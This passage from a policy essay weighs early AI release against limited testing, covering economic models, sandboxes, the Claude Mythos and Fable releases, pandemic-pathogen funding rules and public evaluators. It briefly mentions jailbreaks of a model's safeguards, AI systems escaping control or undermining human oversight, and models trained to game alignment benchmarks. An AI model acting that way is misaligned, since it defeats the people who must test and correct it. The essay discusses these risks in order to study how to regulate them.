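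Gans's manuscript has the same payoffs, but some of its printed results differ from what the algebra gives. For reversible adoption it has d − δb instead of d + δb, which would raise the cutoff from 49% to 90%. A 90% cutoff is too high, because full adoption already loses 0.44 on average at a 60% chance of harm. The printed formula for partial adoption gives 77% instead of 59%. The manuscript also puts the upper limit for irreversible adoption at 42%, which is too high because it does not compare partial adoption with never adopting. At a 40% chance of harm, the best partial level would lose about 0.09 compared with never adopting. These corrections do not change Gans's main conclusion that when people can learn only through use, learning often favours faster adoption, and more so when adoption is reversible.

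The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that only adoption can reveal the harm. Gans calls the alternative "lab learning", in which researchers find the harm without any adoption. In the reversible case with a 40% chance of harm, a planner who waited one period for a harmless test that would catch 72% of real dangers would do as well as one who adopted at once, and a more sensitive test would make waiting better. Gans accepts that lab learning could be the cheapest way to learn and recommends trying to make it more precise. The disagreement with people who want tests before release is therefore partly about how much a test can detect, which can be measured.

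### The same model with a catastrophe in it

A technology that disrupts schools or spreads falsehoods might do three times as much damage as good. A catastrophe would do far more damage. The table gives the cutoffs for both cases, with everything else unchanged.

| Planner's choice | Highest chance of harm, damage 3 | Highest chance of harm, damage 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Full adoption, ignoring learning | 33% | 0.10% |
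| Full adoption, reversible | 49% | 0.19% |
| Full adoption, irreversible | 21% | 0.053% |
| Partial adoption, irreversible | 37.5% | 0.12% |

Even at a damage of 1,000, learning nearly doubles the risk that a planner should accept when adoption is reversible. But in the two-period model, learning multiplies the acceptable risk by less than 1 + δ, however large the damage is. A 1% chance of harm would be far above every cutoff in the right-hand column.

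A defender of early release could fairly object that two periods are too few, because a safe technology would bring benefits for decades. If the second period stood for the whole future, with each later period worth 10% less than the one before, the cutoff for a reversible release would rise to about 1%. But an irreversible mistake would also do harm for longer, so the cutoff for full adoption without the possibility of reversal would fall to about 0.01%. A longer horizon therefore strengthens the case for learning by release only where society can undo the release.

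Gans replies that the paper is about ordinary harms. The manuscript names job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, and compares them to the harms people feared from earlier information technology. In a footnote, Gans says that most worries about catastrophe concern artificial general intelligence, not AI as developers were then building it, which he regards as a machine for making predictions. Reading the paper as advice to gamble with human survival would be unfair, but it opens with the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause on training the most powerful systems, and *Economic Policy*'s summary describes the letter's concerns as ranging from misinformation to the end of humanity. The model addresses the letter's concern about misinformation. Cybersecurity is harder to place, because Gans counts it as an ordinary harm while Narayanan and Kapoor's critic treats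 it as a reason for extraordinary measures.

Even for ordinary harms, the model assumes that the technology is the same in both periods, so whatever the planner learns remains true. But AI developers replace their systems with more capable ones every few months. In the reversible case with damage of 3 and a 40% chance of harm, full adoption was worth 0.34. Suppose there is an even chance that the second-period system is so different that its chance of harm is 40% again, whatever happened with the first. After an uneventful first period, the planner would still see a 20% chance of harm in the second, and full adoption at the start would be worth only about 0.02. The argument for release therefore depends on lessons carrying over from one system to the next. Lessons about how people use chatbots probably do. It is less clear that the mild failures of a weak system help much in predicting how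 a stronger one would fail.

*The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), a commentary by Gans for general readers, is more cautious than the model's reversible case would suggest. Because unintended consequences are often hard to reverse, it recommends more small-scale experiments, which can identify harms in time to limit the damage. It also recommends institutions and infrastructure that would make adoption easier to undo. One of its historical examples is leaded petrol, which governments eventually banned, though the bans could not undo the lead poisoning that had already happened.

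The preference for small experiments fits the irreversible version of the model, where partial adoption is often best. But in the model a small experiment has no special advantage as a source of information, because the damage and the chance of learning shrink together. An experiment that reduces the damage by more than it reduces the learning is much more attractive. If a single user could do all the damage, as someone might with a system that helped design a pathogen, small experiments are much less attractive, because releasing the system to 1% of its potential users would not remove 99% of the risk.

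A later paper, *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), models learning from use and learning from delay together. It classes Gans's work as a model of learning by doing and describes the risk of such learning as irreversibly scaling up a dangerous technology. It recommends a cap on how fast use can grow, adjusted as evidence comes in, and shows that this cap gives the best guarantee against the worst case when a regulator does not know how the firm learns or what it wants. Under the cap, a developer could keep learning from releases but could not expand from a few users to everyone at once.

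AEI's *The Mirage of "Pro-Worker AI" via Public Policy* (2026) reports on Gans's more recent critique of a proposal that governments steer AI toward helping workers instead of replacing them. Gans doubts, as in the earlier paper, that officials can plan a technology's effects in advance, but the critique does not cover catastrophic risk.

### American policies that encourage trial by use

The US government has adopted some of this reasoning. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for a "try-first" culture for AI across American industry. It also proposes regulatory sandboxes in which companies and researchers could quickly deploy and test AI tools if they share their data and results openly. The sharing requirement fits the economic argument because it gives rivals information they would otherwise have to repeat the trial to get.

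Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025, and the Senate Commerce Committee's announcement linked it to the Action Plan's endorsement of sandboxes. According to Jakub Kraus (2026), in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*, a company could ask a federal agency to waive a regulation that hindered its AI product. The agency would consider, among other things, how the company planned to reduce foreseeable risks. If the agency refused, the company could appeal to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which would make the final decision. Each waiver would last up to two years and could be renewed four times, for a maximum of ten years. The office would also send Congress an annual list of regulations to repeal or amend based on the results of the trials.

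Such a waiver works much like a subsidy. In the five-developer example, a waiver that saved the developer more than 6 in compliance costs would lead it to run the trial without public money. Under the bill, the company would still bear some of the harm. Kraus notes that the bill could not waive federal statutes or state laws and would preserve consumers' existing rights to sue. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Unveils SANDBOX Act to Ease Federal AI Rules* adds that companies would have to publicly disclose their participation and report any harm to regulators within 72 hours.

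Those safeguards suit bounded harms, and most of the rules that businesses want relaxed deal with such harms. Kraus's examples include lenders' duty to explain why they refused someone credit, guidance to banks on managing the risks of their quantitative models, and transport rules that assume a human driver. A lender that treats applicants unfairly can compensate them, and a regulator who hears of it within 72 hours can act. Neither a lawsuit nor a 72-hour report would help much after a shared catastrophe. If Congress applied the same waivers to rules on the most dangerous systems, the bill would encourage trials that could cause irreparable harm.

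Congress has not passed the bill. The latest action listed in LegisLetter's *S. 2750* is the bill's referral to committee on 10 September 2025. The Center for American Progress's *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse for Unfettered Deregulation* (2026) called the bill an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation.

The CLARITY Act, a bill mainly about digital assets, proposed a narrower scheme of "AI Innovation Labs" in which financial companies could test AI under relaxed oversight. In August 2026, 78 organisations asked the Senate to remove these provisions, as PYMNTS reported in *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox Proposal in CLARITY Act* (2026). They wanted existing consumer, civil rights and financial rules to apply to companies developing and deploying AI, but did not object to the work itself. The bill stalled in September amid opposition from Democrats and a handful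 of Republicans, according to CBS News. It lost the procedural vote by 49 to 50, and senators had still not voted on final passage in November, according to EconoTimes's *Lummis Frames CLARITY Act Dispute Around Crypto Contract Terms* (2026).

Sandboxes are further along elsewhere. Kraus lists programmes running or in preparation in Utah, Texas, Spain, Brazil, Singapore and the UK, and the European Union's AI Act requires member states to set them up.

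American policy has not consistently favored release, either. In mid-2026, the Trump administration halted the deployment of Anthropic's model Fable. It said Fable could come back online once the company had fixed a "jailbreak", a way of getting round the model's safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #173*, argued that no such fix was possible, because a model that is good at writing secure code will also have skills that help an attacker. The government reversed a release after learning something from it, much as Gans's planner would. It could do so because Anthropic had kept the model on servers it controlled, and could not have done so if the company had published the weights.

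## The case for requiring limited tests before release

Many people who accept that some harms appear only in use still want the first use to be small. They would let a developer release a new system to a limited group, watch what happens, and have a regulator decide whether to allow a wider release. In Gans's model, a smaller trial reduces the chance of learning along with the damage, so the model gives this plan little support. The plan makes sense if a small group of users can reveal far more than its share of the problems, as it often can. A fault that harms one user in a hundred will almost certainly appear among the first thousand users, and the next ten million will add little to what the developer knows.

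### How big the test should be

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, build this pattern into a model with two periods. A single developer has finished an AI system. In the first period, it either releases the system to everyone or tests it on a limited group. With m users, the chance of getting useful information is

π = (m/κ)^α,

where κ is the smallest group that is certain to provide it. The exponent α is less than 1, so doubling the group less than doubles the chance of learning. In the second period, the system either goes to everyone or comes off the market. If the first period taught nothing, people have to make that decision on their original beliefs.

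The system benefits its users, who pay for it, but it may harm everyone else in proportion to the number of users. The developer bears little or none of that harm and thinks it less likely than the rest of society does. Guerreiro and colleagues treat this difference in beliefs as an honest disagreement that nobody can resolve by arguing.

Suppose that full use for one period is worth 1 to society before counting any harm. Society sees a 40% chance that the system is harmful, in which case full use does damage of 10. A test on 20% of the population would show for certain whether the system is harmful, α is ½, and a payoff in the second period counts for 90% of the same payoff in the first. Full use in the first period then has an expected payoff of −3 (1 − 0.4 × 10). Learning whether the system is harmful is worth 0.54 (0.9 × 0.6), because there is a 60% chance that it will prove harmless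 and everyone can use it in the second period.

| Share of the population in the test | Chance of learning | Expected payoff to society |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 |
| 1% | 22% | 0.09 |
| 4% | 45% | 0.12 |
| 20% | 100% | −0.06 |
| 100% | 100% | −2.46 |

The best test covers about 4% of the population. It leaves a better than even chance of learning nothing, but a larger one would do too much harm. In general, the best size is

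m = κ(αΛN/κ)^(1/(1 − α)), up to a maximum of κ,

where N is the population and Λ is the expected gain from having the information, divided by the expected loss from full use in the first period. If the chance of learning were simply proportional to use, as Gans assumes, no test of any size would be worthwhile with these numbers.

A developer who bore none of the harm would ignore all this and sell to everyone at once.

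### Why taxes fail when developers' beliefs are hidden

The textbook remedy is to charge the developer for the harm. A regulator could bill the developer for any damage after it occurs. If the developer also estimated a 40% chance of harm, it would then face the same expected gains and losses as society and would choose the 4% test.

But suppose the developer thinks the chance of harm is only 5%. It expects to pay 0.5 in damages on a full release that earns it 1, so it releases to everyone. The expected loss to society is 2.46. Even though the damages are set correctly, any developer who put the chance below 10% would do the same, because it would expect to pay less than it earns.

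Bankruptcy weakens the deterrent further. Suppose a developer can never pay more than it earned from sales. Even if it agreed with society that the chance of harm is 40%, it would expect to pay only 0.4 out of revenue of 1, so it would release to everyone.

A regulator could instead charge the developer in advance, based on the regulator's own estimate of the harm. The charge for full use in the first period would be 4, and the charge in the second period would depend on what the first had revealed. This removes most of the problem, since the developer's optimism no longer reduces its bill. But the developer is still too confident that the system will prove harmless. It puts the chance at 95%, so it values an informative test at 0.86 instead of 0.54, and it tests on 10% of the population instead of 4%. Society gains 0.08 on average, a third less than it could have gained.

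The regulator can correct this too, by adding a charge that offsets the developer's excessive hopes for the test. In the example, the extra charge is 0.32 times the chance that the test will be informative. To calculate it, the regulator has to know that the developer's estimate is 5%. If the regulator asks, the developer does best to report the regulator's own estimate, a 40% chance of harm, because it then pays no extra charge.

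The regulator also cannot solve the problem by setting one tax rate for everybody. Suppose one developer thinks the chance of harm is 5% and another thinks it is 40%. At any single rate that held both to small tests, the first would test on about two and a half times as many people as the second, so a rate that suited one would be wrong for the other.

### Why a ceiling works better

Guerreiro and colleagues show that a two-stage approval rule avoids these difficulties. In the first stage, the regulator either permits full release or limits the developer to a test of a stated size. In the second, after seeing the results, it either approves the system for everyone or orders the developer to withdraw it.

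In the example, the regulator sets the ceiling at 4%. Both developers want to sell to more people, so both sell to exactly 4%. The regulator needs only its own estimate of the harm to calculate the ceiling, and the developers gain nothing by misreporting theirs. The rule also works even if a disaster would bankrupt the developer, because it doesn't rely on collecting money afterward.

Taxes could achieve the same result if they were extreme enough. Guerreiro and colleagues describe a tax that takes more than all of a developer's revenue unless the developer tests on exactly the number of people the regulator chose, which in effect sets a ceiling on the size of the test. An ordinary tax that rises steadily with the number of users fails in their model.

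The approval rule is ideal only when judged by the regulator's beliefs, which the model uses to measure welfare. If the optimistic developer were right about the 5%, an immediate full release would be worth about 1.36 on average and the rule only 0.41. If the regulator were right, the full release would lose 2.46 and the rule would gain 0.12. Applying the rule when the developer is right therefore loses a lot of value (about 0.95), but less than allowing a full release when the regulator is right (about 2.58).

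The 2026 paper also assumes that the system already exists. In an earlier version, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) let the developer decide how novel to make the system, and concluded that testing and approval could not guarantee the right choice. A developer might build something too novel, or not novel enough, before the regulator had anything to test.

The model is also limited in what it can show about underexperimentation, because its only developer makes money from every test user and has no rival to wait for. A ceiling can hold back a developer who wants to go too far, but it cannot get anyone to run an unprofitable trial. In the five-developer example, where nobody runs the trial, a ceiling would change nothing, and somebody would still have to pay for the test.

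### Harm that does not shrink with the test

In the model, a test on 4% of the population does 4% of the harm of full use. Guerreiro and colleagues allow the harm to be very large and mention catastrophes, but they always multiply it by the number of users. This assumption suits fraud, misinformation and political polarisation, where each additional user adds some damage, but not a system that could let a single user do all the damage or one that might escape its developer's control during the test.

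Suppose the harmful version of the system in the example did its full damage of 10 however few people used it. The expected harm would be 4 for a test of any size. The 4% test would have an expected payoff of about −3.7, which is worse than releasing to everyone, because society would take the whole risk and get little of the benefit. The right size for the test would be zero, so the argument for trying the system on a few users first would no longer apply. People could still learn about it in other ways, such as testing it in isolation.

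Irreversible releases also fit awkwardly into the model by Guerreiro and colleagues. It represents them by giving the second period no weight, so a test has no later decision to improve. The rule is then to allow a system if its expected benefits exceed its expected harm and forbid it otherwise. But a developer that cannot take a system back can still decide whether to expand its release. Gans's irreversible case includes that option, and a limited start is often best in that case.

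### When a little evidence makes a developer too bold

The approval rule assumes that test results are public, but a developer usually learns more about its own system than the regulator does. The regulator may not even know what kind of evidence the developer is collecting. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) ask how a regulator can get the best guaranteed outcome, whatever the developer learns.

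In the model, a developer raises the level of a technology over time and cannot lower it again. The level might stand for the size of an AI model or how widely people use it. The developer learns as it goes and can stop at any time. It always wants to go at least as far as the regulator would on the same evidence, perhaps because others would bear part of the damage.

The best guarantee comes from charging a fixed fee at the start, leaving progress untaxed up to a certain level, and banning any progress beyond it. Since the fee does not depend on how far the developer goes, it does not affect when the developer stops. Up to the limit, the developer is therefore free to respond to signs of danger. If it wants to stop, the more cautious regulator would want the same on that evidence. A tax on each step could make the developer stop for financial reasons when further progress would have been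 good for everyone.

The hard limit protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism, where a developer becomes confident enough to continue, but not so confident that a regulator with the same information would agree.

Suppose there is a 40% chance that the next step is safe. A safe step produces a gain of 1, all of which goes to the developer. A dangerous step causes society a loss of 9, including a loss of 1 to the developer. With no further evidence, the developer expects to lose 0.2, so it does not take the step.

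Now suppose the developer has a private test that catches half of all dangerous systems and never raises a false alarm. If the system passes, the chance that it is safe rises to 57%, and the developer goes ahead. The overall chance that the system is dangerous and still passes is 30%, so society's expected payoff falls from 0 to −2.3 (0.4 × 1 − 0.3 × 9). The test does harm even though it detects real dangers, because without it the developer would have been too worried to continue.

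With these numbers, any test that catches between a third and about 93% of dangerous systems leaves society worse off than no test at all. A test that catches fewer doesn't change the developer's decision, and one that catches more lets through so few dangerous systems that the benefits outweigh the harm. An absence of bad news can mislead a developer in the same way. Koh and Sanguanmoo found that, without a hard limit, the worst kind of learning is one where occasional bad news is the only sign of danger. As long as none arrives, the developer becomes just confident enough to continue.

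In a 2025 revision of the paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo apply this to Sam Altman's argument that developers make AI safe by releasing it gradually and learning from experience. They reply that the prospect of learning is not in itself reassuring. They also suggest that weak optimism may explain why some AI scientists publicly worry about the technology but keep developing it.

A hard limit also stops developers who have excellent private evidence of safety, because the regulator cannot tell them apart from those who are only weakly optimistic. Both versions of the paper propose raising the limit when the regulator's own information is reassuring and lowering it when it is not. How much society loses then depends on how well the regulator can gather information. The 2025 version, which drops the fee, adds that a regulator would have no reason to abandon such a limit later. If a developer stops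 early, the regulator can infer that going further would be a mistake, so a developer cannot get a looser limit by pretending to give up.

Koh and Sanguanmoo do not think worst-case planning is usually a good guide to policy. They defend it here because some technologies fail rarely but severely, and that is when periods without failures are most likely to create misplaced confidence. Their model and the one by Guerreiro and colleagues both assume that developers want to go further than society would like. Where free-riding makes developers want to stop short of that point, the limit may never constrain them.

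### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

Anthropic began the best-known limited test of a frontier AI system on 7 April 2026, when it announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, without releasing it to the public. The company said the model was so good at finding security flaws that the software industry needed time to prepare, according to *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026). The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

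Access went to members of a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, so it was paying much of the trial's cost itself.

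The first results came in May, when Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update reported that about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had helped it find in a previous version. Anthropic also scanned more than a thousand open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and use. Reviewers checked 1,752 of the flaws the model had rated as serious, and 91% were real, though only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated.

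The trial also showed that the main difficulty had shifted from finding flaws to fixing them. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some patches were still in progress, but several maintainers, many of them volunteers, had asked the company to slow down.

This is good evidence for both sides of the argument about early release. The overload depended on how quickly people outside Anthropic could work, so a test inside the company would probably not have revealed its extent. But Anthropic learned about it from about 50 organisations, without releasing the model to everyone.

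Guerreiro and colleagues cite Glasswing as the kind of limited release that their model predicts. In their model, a test is safer when it has fewer users, but Anthropic also chose users who had strong reasons to defend software and few to attack it. That choice probably reduced the danger far more than having fewer users alone would have. It also limited what Anthropic could learn, since defenders who use an AI system as intended reveal little about how criminals would misuse it.

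Besides serving as a test, Glasswing reduced the damage that a later release by Anthropic or a competitor could do, with each flaw its partners repaired. That benefit depends on repairing flaws before such a release. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months and might release them without safeguards. Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, provided they met its security requirements. It also said that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release.

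Ten days later, a related model called Fable 5 was already in public use. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company, the American and British governments and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards without finding a method that broadly disabled them. Anthropic expected somebody would eventually find one.

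The statement announced the withdrawal that ended Fable's first release. The government had used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from accessing the model, and the company could comply only by switching it off for everyone. Anthropic said the reported jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

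Nobody had set up a two-stage rule. Anthropic chose the size of the test, judged the results and decided when to release, and the government intervened only after the model had reached hundreds of millions of people. A formal rule would have had the government decide before the release and given the company some idea of what it had to prove.

Anthropic later kept offering both a public and a restricted version. According to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, Fable 5.1 became generally available on 1 September. It refuses high-risk requests in cybersecurity and the life sciences or passes them to other models. Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, is available only to organisations Anthropic has vetted.

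### Sandboxes that loosen rules

Both groups of economists cite regulatory sandboxes as real examples of their policies, but the resemblance is partial. In the models, the sandbox restricts a developer who could otherwise release to everyone, whereas most actual sandboxes relax existing rules that would make a launch difficult. Evidence that limits are useful therefore does not automatically support waiving rules.

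Britain's Financial Conduct Authority announced the oldest of these programmes, for new financial products, in 2015 and opened it to applications in 2016. More than 50 countries have since introduced their own. *Regulatory Sandboxes* (Allen, 2025) reviews what a decade of these programmes has shown.

The best measurements come from economists at the Bank for International Settlements, who studied the British firms' access to capital, survival and patents. They concluded that the sandbox helped young firms raise money and encouraged innovation, but they could not rule out that investors simply treated admission as the regulator's endorsement. They also warned that their results do not prove that sandboxes benefit society, because sandboxes cost public money and regulators have other aims, such as protecting consumers and keeping the financial system stable.

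None of this measures whether the tests revealed harms that would otherwise have reached more people. The regulator said in its 2017 review that it had worked with firms to design safeguards for consumers, but it was assessing its own programme. Allen also doubts that regulators learn as much as they hope to. The firms that take part are not typical of their industry, and officials who work closely with them may come to share their outlook. The financial evidence therefore supports the claim that sandboxes help firms, but does little to show that small trials protect the public.

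Cross-border trials have been even harder. An international network of financial regulators invited firms to test products in several countries at once. Allen reports that 38 firms applied, nine passed the assessment and two reached live testing, and that the network never ran a second round. AI companies usually operate in many countries, so they could face the same difficulty.

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required every member state to have at least one AI sandbox running by 2 August 2026, alone or jointly with other members. The Act describes these sandboxes as controlled environments for developing, training, testing and validating AI systems for a limited time. Britain and Norway already had AI sandboxes focused on privacy law.

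Guerreiro and colleagues think that Europe's combination of bans and sandboxes closely resembles their ideal policy, whereas America's reliance on lawsuits after the fact fits a world where developers understand the risks better than regulators do. The comparison is too generous to Europe in one respect, because the Act requires governments to offer sandboxes but does not require developers to use them. A developer who is confident that its system is safe can meet the Act's other requirements and go straight to market, and in the model the ceiling is most needed to restrain the most confident developers.

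## How each remedy can be rewritten to pay for safe evidence

Developers can free-ride on each other's tests as well as on releases, and a two-stage approval rule doesn't prevent this. Suppose one of the five developers could test the system in an isolated environment. The test costs 3 and yields 40% of the information a release would, so the results are worth 1.6 to each developer and 8 to all five. The developer who runs the test loses 1.4 (1.6 − 3), while the five together gain 5 (8 − 3). Nobody runs the test because each developer would rather wait for another to do it.

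A subsidy of 1.5 is enough to get the test run. The economists' case for paying developers to experiment therefore still holds, provided the money goes to a different kind of trial. Society could expect to lose about 90 from a subsidised release with a 1% risk of catastrophe. It gains 5 from the subsidised test, minus any expected harm from the test itself.

If the test could cause the same catastrophe as a release, it would stop being worthwhile at a risk of about 0.05%, half the level for the release, because the test yields less information. The developer, who bears only 1% of the harm, would accept the 1.5 at any risk up to about 0.1%. So a subsidy for tests still needs a safety condition. Somebody besides the developer also has to see the results, because in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model a middling private test can make a developer too bold.

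### Cost-sharing for tests and secure facilities

The rewritten version of cost-sharing reimburses part of the cost of evaluations and the secure facilities in which to run them, rather than part of the cost of any trial. The developer pays for putting a system into use. In the example, reimbursing any fraction above 47% is enough. Facilities are particularly worth funding because the quality of the isolation largely determines how risky a test is, and because several developers can share one.

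The developer should have to write down in advance what question the test will answer and what result would count as a failure, then hand over the results whatever they are. Otherwise, the easiest way to collect the money is to relabel ordinary product testing as safety work. A test of how well a model writes code, for example, is useful for both marketing and safety. A funder should also forbid the subtler abuse of using the funded test as training material, since a set of hacking tasks built to measure a model can also teach it to hack.

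Critics can object that public money for tests frees company money for release. If a developer would have run the test anyway, perhaps because a customer insisted, the 1.5 buys no additional evidence and the developer can spend it on launching sooner. A funder can reduce this problem by reimbursing only what a developer spends above its past level, although a developer that expects the scheme could cut its testing beforehand to lower that level. Providing evaluators' time or access to a facility instead of money also helps, unless the developer would have bought the same thing anyway.

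How much the objection matters depends on who gets the money. The largest developers have revenues in the billions, so a grant of a few million wouldn't speed up their releases much or persuade them to run a test they didn't want to run. The same sum matters much more to an outside evaluator. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, was raising funds when it said in a progress report that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026 (METR, 2025). Outsiders are therefore usually the better recipients of money for testing the largest developers' models, though cost-sharing may still influence smaller developers.

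### When a funder stopped paying for dangerous trials

The US government has already had to decide whether to pay for experiments that could harm people everywhere. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, both with American funding, reported that they had made forms of bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to learn whether bird flu could cause a human pandemic and which mutations to watch for, but a virus that escaped from the laboratory might have caused such a pandemic.

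In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the government stopped funding new experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. It asked scientists already doing such work to pause voluntarily. It later exempted some projects, and it lifted the funding pause in December 2017.

Scientists disagreed widely about the risk. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) started with the recorded rate of accidental infections in American high-containment laboratories, about two per thousand laboratory-years. They multiplied this by a 5% to 60% chance that one infection with a transmissible flu would spread widely. By their estimate, each year of the work in one laboratory carried a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic and an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million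 deaths. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, Fouchier (2015) allowed for the extra precautions at the Rotterdam laboratory and concluded that an infection would spread beyond it less than once in 33 billion years.

Fouchier's figure is more than three million times lower than the bottom of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, and nobody could settle the disagreement from experience. Fouchier was right that general accident records say little about a laboratory with unusual safeguards. But multiplying the effects of those safeguards together is valid only if they fail independently, and a single careless or dishonest act can defeat several. An AI funder who needed an agreed risk estimate before setting a subsidy or tax would face the same difficulty.

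A funder can avoid some disagreement about how dangerous an experiment is by comparing it with other methods. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) proposed studying single viral proteins, modelling them on computers and comparing the genes of strains that do and don't infect people. They argued that these methods would be safer and more useful for vaccines and treatments. Defenders of the ferret experiments replied that only a whole virus in a living animal could show that particular mutations were enough for airborne spread. Both sides could accept that the alternatives were less dangerous without agreeing on how dangerous the original experiments were.

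The rules that replaced the pause in 2017 included such a condition. Officials were to fund an experiment that might create a more dangerous pandemic pathogen only if no feasible, equally effective method carried less risk.

The words "equally effective" leave a large loophole. In the five-developer example, the test yields only 40% of the information that the release does, so it isn't equally effective, and a funder who applied the rule literally could pay for the release. It would be better to ask whether the extra information is worth the extra danger. The release yields information worth 20 instead of 8, a gain of 12, but at a 1% risk it also adds an expected harm of about 100.

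The government's reviewers examined only a handful of projects under the 2017 rules, partly because an experiment qualified only if someone judged beforehand that it was likely to create such a pathogen. A broader policy was due to take effect in May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the White House science office had written a replacement, which was due within 120 days. The National Institutes of Health suspended dozens of studies that summer, and the deadline passed in September without a new policy. Under the order, a researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

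That threat is serious for a virologist who depends on federal grants, but frontier AI developers mostly pay for their own experiments. A government that only refuses to fund dangerous releases will therefore prevent few of them. The precedent is more useful for writing the conditions of grants that developers or evaluators want.

### Prizes for finding failures

If a developer ignores most of the harm that a failed release would do to others, a prize for a successful release gives it one more reason to take the risk. The prize could instead reward anyone who demonstrates a serious failure under safe conditions or invents a test that finds failures other tests miss.

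If the test has a 10% chance of finding a serious failure, a prize paid only if it finds one would have to exceed 14 to make up a developer's shortfall of 1.4. An outsider with no use for the information would need a prize of more than 30.

Offering the larger sum to outsiders may still be wiser, because a developer paid for finding flaws in its own system has a reason to leave some in. Outsiders can cheat too, by exaggerating trivial problems or reporting one flaw as several. The funder should therefore pay only after independent judges reproduce the failure, and base the amount on its severity.

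Prizes for better ways of measuring risk address a more basic need. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled ways to measure whether increasingly powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, standard tests of whether a model behaves as its developer intends, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them. A funder could prepare several models with hidden faults, keep the list of faults secret and reward the method that found the most faults with the fewest false alarms. Contestants would learn to look for the kinds of fault the funder tended to plant, so each round would need new kinds. A method that finds planted faults might also miss those that arise naturally.

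Halac and colleagues recommend a contest that keeps results secret until a deadline. That secrecy needs an exception, because someone who discovers in January that a model can help build a weapon shouldn't wait until December to report it. Contestants could report failures immediately and confidentially to the funder and the affected developer. The other contestants still wouldn't know how anyone else was doing, which is what keeps them hopeful in the economists' model.

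Developers sometimes pay for new tests. In 2024, Anthropic announced that it would fund outsiders to build benchmarks, as Digital Trends reported in *Anthropic aims to fix one of the biggest problems in AI*. This can produce useful tests, but the company being tested chooses which ones to fund.

### Public evaluators

The designated experimenter becomes a public evaluator, which runs tests and never releases anything. It spends 3 to produce information worth 8, and five developers don't each have to run the same test. The evaluator needs access to a system before release and the right to publish its findings.

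Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests the most powerful models before release. The government created its forerunner in 2023 with an initial £100 million. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, in October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, along with £100 million for a national AI biosecurity lab. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says the package is meant to spread AI's benefits and protect the country from threats. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will give the biosecurity lab up to £200 million in resources between them. If they give the full amount, two-thirds of the lab's announced support will come from companies whose products it may have reason to criticise.

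The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It has had far less money. Congress allotted up to $10 million to its predecessor in 2024. That year OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major models before and after release, and it published joint test results with the British institute on one model from each company. But in April 2026 the newsletter Transformer called government evaluations "broken" in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

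Both bodies have relied on companies to grant access voluntarily, so a developer can offer only a few days with a model, or a version without its strongest tools, and then advertise that the government has tested it. Even OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a one-time attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model might do in real use. A public evaluator should therefore say how long it had, what it couldn't examine and which tests it would have run with more time.

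### Evaluators inside the companies

For several years, outsiders mostly tested models much as a customer would use them. OpenAI has supported such tests on early versions of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 they covered autonomy, deception, laboratory planning and cyberattacks. But a model can also do harm while its developer is training it or using it internally. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues for placing evaluators inside the companies, with access to staff, documents and internal systems. The evaluators can study dangers that arise before release, and the developer can share sensitive material without sending it outside the company.

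Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first such arrangement, with METR, on 15 October. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, with company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto METR's conclusions, as Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasised. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators.

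| Evaluator and company | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
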